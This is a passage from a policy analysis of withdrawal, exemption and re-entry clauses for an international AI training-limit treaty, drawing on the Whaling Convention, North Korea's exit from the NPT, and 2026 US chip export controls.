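The same clause can therefore raise or reduce coverage. A's position in the second case is closer to that of the United States, though much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan.

Joint acceptance leaves all three states under the earlier limit. B and C do not have to accept a stricter limit that A avoids, but A loses nothing by refusing it. If the stricter limit would have halved training, the whaling clause would still reduce the total by 20 per cent, as long as B did not opt out and A did not expand. Joint acceptance would reduce the total further only if A agreed to a common cut of more than 20 per cent.

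### Narrow research exemptions

Japan's special permits show how far a research exemption can undermine a limit, but negotiators would face pressure to include such an exemption in an AI agreement. Researchers may need to study a powerful model to learn how to control it, and a ban on all such work could prolong the danger.

A narrow exemption would require other members' approval before training starts and would cap the computing power used. It could borrow the International Court of Justice's test of whether a programme's design is reasonable in relation to its aims. Japan had been running its whaling programme for most of a decade when the Court ruled. An AI project could be finished within months, so members would have to apply the test beforehand.

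The drafters would also have to decide what happens to a research model when the research ends. The model could be far more valuable than the meat from Japan's research whaling, and its owners could keep using it indefinitely. The exemption could bar commercial and military use and require the state to delete the model or place it under joint control after the research.

A leading state would be most likely to refuse limits on military research. But if a training limit exempted national defence, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does, a government could avoid the limit by moving a project to its defence ministry.

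### North Korea and Article X

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Under Article X, a member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. *NPT Withdrawal*, by Bunn and Rhinelander, says the notice was meant to let the Council deal with a withdrawal that threatened peace.

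North Korea tested the clause over ten years:

1. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its nuclear material and asked to take samples at two waste sites. North Korea refused. In early 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, a power it had never used before, as the International Peace Institute (2010) recounts.
2. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice. Its reasons were a military exercise that it called threatening and the inspectors' alleged lack of objectivity.
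3. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before the three months ended.
4. On 10 January 2003, weeks after expelling UN monitors, it revived the notice and said it would be out the next day. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) explain the reasoning: all but one day of the notice period had already passed in 1993.
5. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions.

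In its 2003 statement, North Korea said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS, 2003). Governments have never agreed on whether it left the treaty lawfully. When the three-month waiting period ended in April 2003, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because it had not followed the withdrawal procedure, according to Voice of America's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003). The dispute made little practical difference, since the inspectors had gone and the weapons programme continued.

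A treaty could easily block North Korea's argument about the single remaining day by providing that a suspended notice lapses and that a state which changes its mind must start the notice period again. It could also keep inspectors in place until that period ends. Relying on the Security Council is a bigger problem for AI, because the United States and China are permanent members and can veto any action against themselves.

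Finke counts no other withdrawal from the NPT. The treaty's wide support may explain this better than the strength of Article X does. But Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that members of Iran's parliament were discussing leaving the treaty.

### Longer notice and duties that outlast membership

Notice periods in comparable treaties vary widely. The table draws mainly on Finke's survey.

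| Treaty | Notice | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| New START, on nuclear arms | 3 months | None; Russia suspended its participation instead |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States left, returned and gave notice again |
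| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | None |

The four-month withdrawal notice period that Finke recommends for AI would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. An AI agreement could also copy a condition from the nuclear prohibition treaty, under which a state that is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. A state could still stop complying without giving notice by suspending its participation, as Russia did under New START, so the treaty should say whether suspension is allowed.

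Longer notice helps only if the departing state cannot use the time to prepare, and a leading state might ignore the duty in MIRI's draft to give up its chips before it leaves. Scher and colleagues mention three stronger mechanisms, though their draft adopts none of them:

- American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that permanently shuts down the other's chip clusters.
- New chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working.
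- Important data centres could be in other countries, which could seize them if their owner's government left.

These would deter states from leaving much more than any treaty wording could. They would also give a rival state power over computers that run banks, hospitals and perhaps weapons. A government would accept them only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than blackmail or sabotage.

The treaty could also omit a withdrawal clause, as Finke would if every capable state joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally leave a treaty without such a clause only if all parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state might still invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. A government determined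 to leave would probably make that argument whether or not an outsider had such a chance.

### No return on better terms

An AI treaty could prevent a return like Iceland's by requiring a returning state to accept all the measures in force when it left and any adopted since. It could also bar new reservations and specify who decides whether a state has met these conditions, which the Whaling Convention left unclear.

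The rule would not stop a state from repeatedly leaving and rejoining. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement soon after its first withdrawal and gave notice of a second four years later. A minimum wait before rejoining, or a longer notice period for a second withdrawal, would make this harder. But a minimum wait would also keep a key state out after a new government had decided to comply.

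A re-entry rule would deter few governments from joining, since they do not join a treaty planning to leave and return. Applying the rule would be harder than getting states to accept it. If the United States offered to rejoin with one exemption, the other members might decide that partial American participation was better than none, and they could agree to waive the rule. It would therefore bind a small state more firmly than a large one.

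### Who could put pressure on the United States or China?

The export controls of late 2026 give some idea of the pressure available. Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using data centres in third countries.

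Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the H100, the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

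That is about three times as many chips as a developer would need to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft within three months, so a treaty with a limit that low would need tighter controls than these. Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have ninety days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk of diversion.

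The United States can therefore restrict China's computing power well beyond its own borders. But it does so to stay ahead, whatever China's policy on AI safety, so China would gain nothing by accepting a limit unless the United States offered to relax the controls. Many members of Congress want to tighten them, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The administration issued the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping amid a fragile trade truce. If the United States did relax the controls, it might do so in exchange for a trade deal instead of an AI agreement.

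The new rule also removed a US export classification for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The United States would need a new legal basis to carry out a treaty that withheld models as well as chips.

China has fewer ways to pressure the United States through AI. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would forbid exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). But it doesn't cover access through websites and apps, or technology that is already public, so American users could keep most of what they have now. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. China probably has more leverage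 through its processing of rare earths, which many electronics and weapons makers need, than through its AI technology.

America's partners have more leverage in theory. The Secure Chips proposal names Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan as producers whose cooperation the American chip controls require. Together they could cut off supplies that the United States could not quickly replace. But all four depend on American military support, so they seem very unlikely to threaten this. Governments could more plausibly bar products from American developers that ignored a measure, though this would not affect models that the companies or the American government used internally.

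For an American president, the most serious risk of opting out would probably be that China would do the same. No clause can create this deterrent, but clauses requiring inspections and early notice can make China's response faster and more certain.

### Would strict clauses keep the leading states out?

A strict clause binds only the states that accept it, and the United States and China can refuse to join. Finke adds that governments are likely to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in most areas of policy, so they will want a plausible way out. He expects that they will be more likely to break a treaty if it leaves them too little freedom.

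Supporters of strict clauses can reply that each government also wants its rival to be bound. An American administration that worries about a Chinese opt-out gains something from a clause that bars both countries from opting out. The whaling states had less reason to want such a clause, since a competitor's extra catch cost them money but did not threaten their security. This reply works only if each side can check that the other is complying, because otherwise a strict clause mainly restrains the more honest government.

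A second reply is that governments accept unusual intrusion when they are frightened enough. Finke points to the nuclear inspections that NPT members allowed, which gave an international body unprecedented control. He assumes that states negotiating an AI limit would see the danger as comparable to that of nuclear war as states saw it in the 1960s. If they don't, they may reject strict clauses, but they would probably also reject or evade any burdensome limit.

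An AI agreement could follow the gradual approach of the Montreal Protocol, in which states join under moderate limits and later tighten them by a procedure that allows no objection. Nearly every country joined the protocol. But a leading AI state could foresee the tightening and refuse to join at the start, and joining would require it to give up more than the chemical producers did.

The objection is strongest for a limit on training. By Epoch AI's figures, an agreement without the United States would cover at most 28 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022, so a weaker clause that the United States accepted could be worth more than a strict one that it rejected. The objection is weaker for incident reports and declarations of large data centres. These duties are much less burdensome than a limit, and a government that demands the right to drop them at will gives the others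 good reason to doubt its promises on training.
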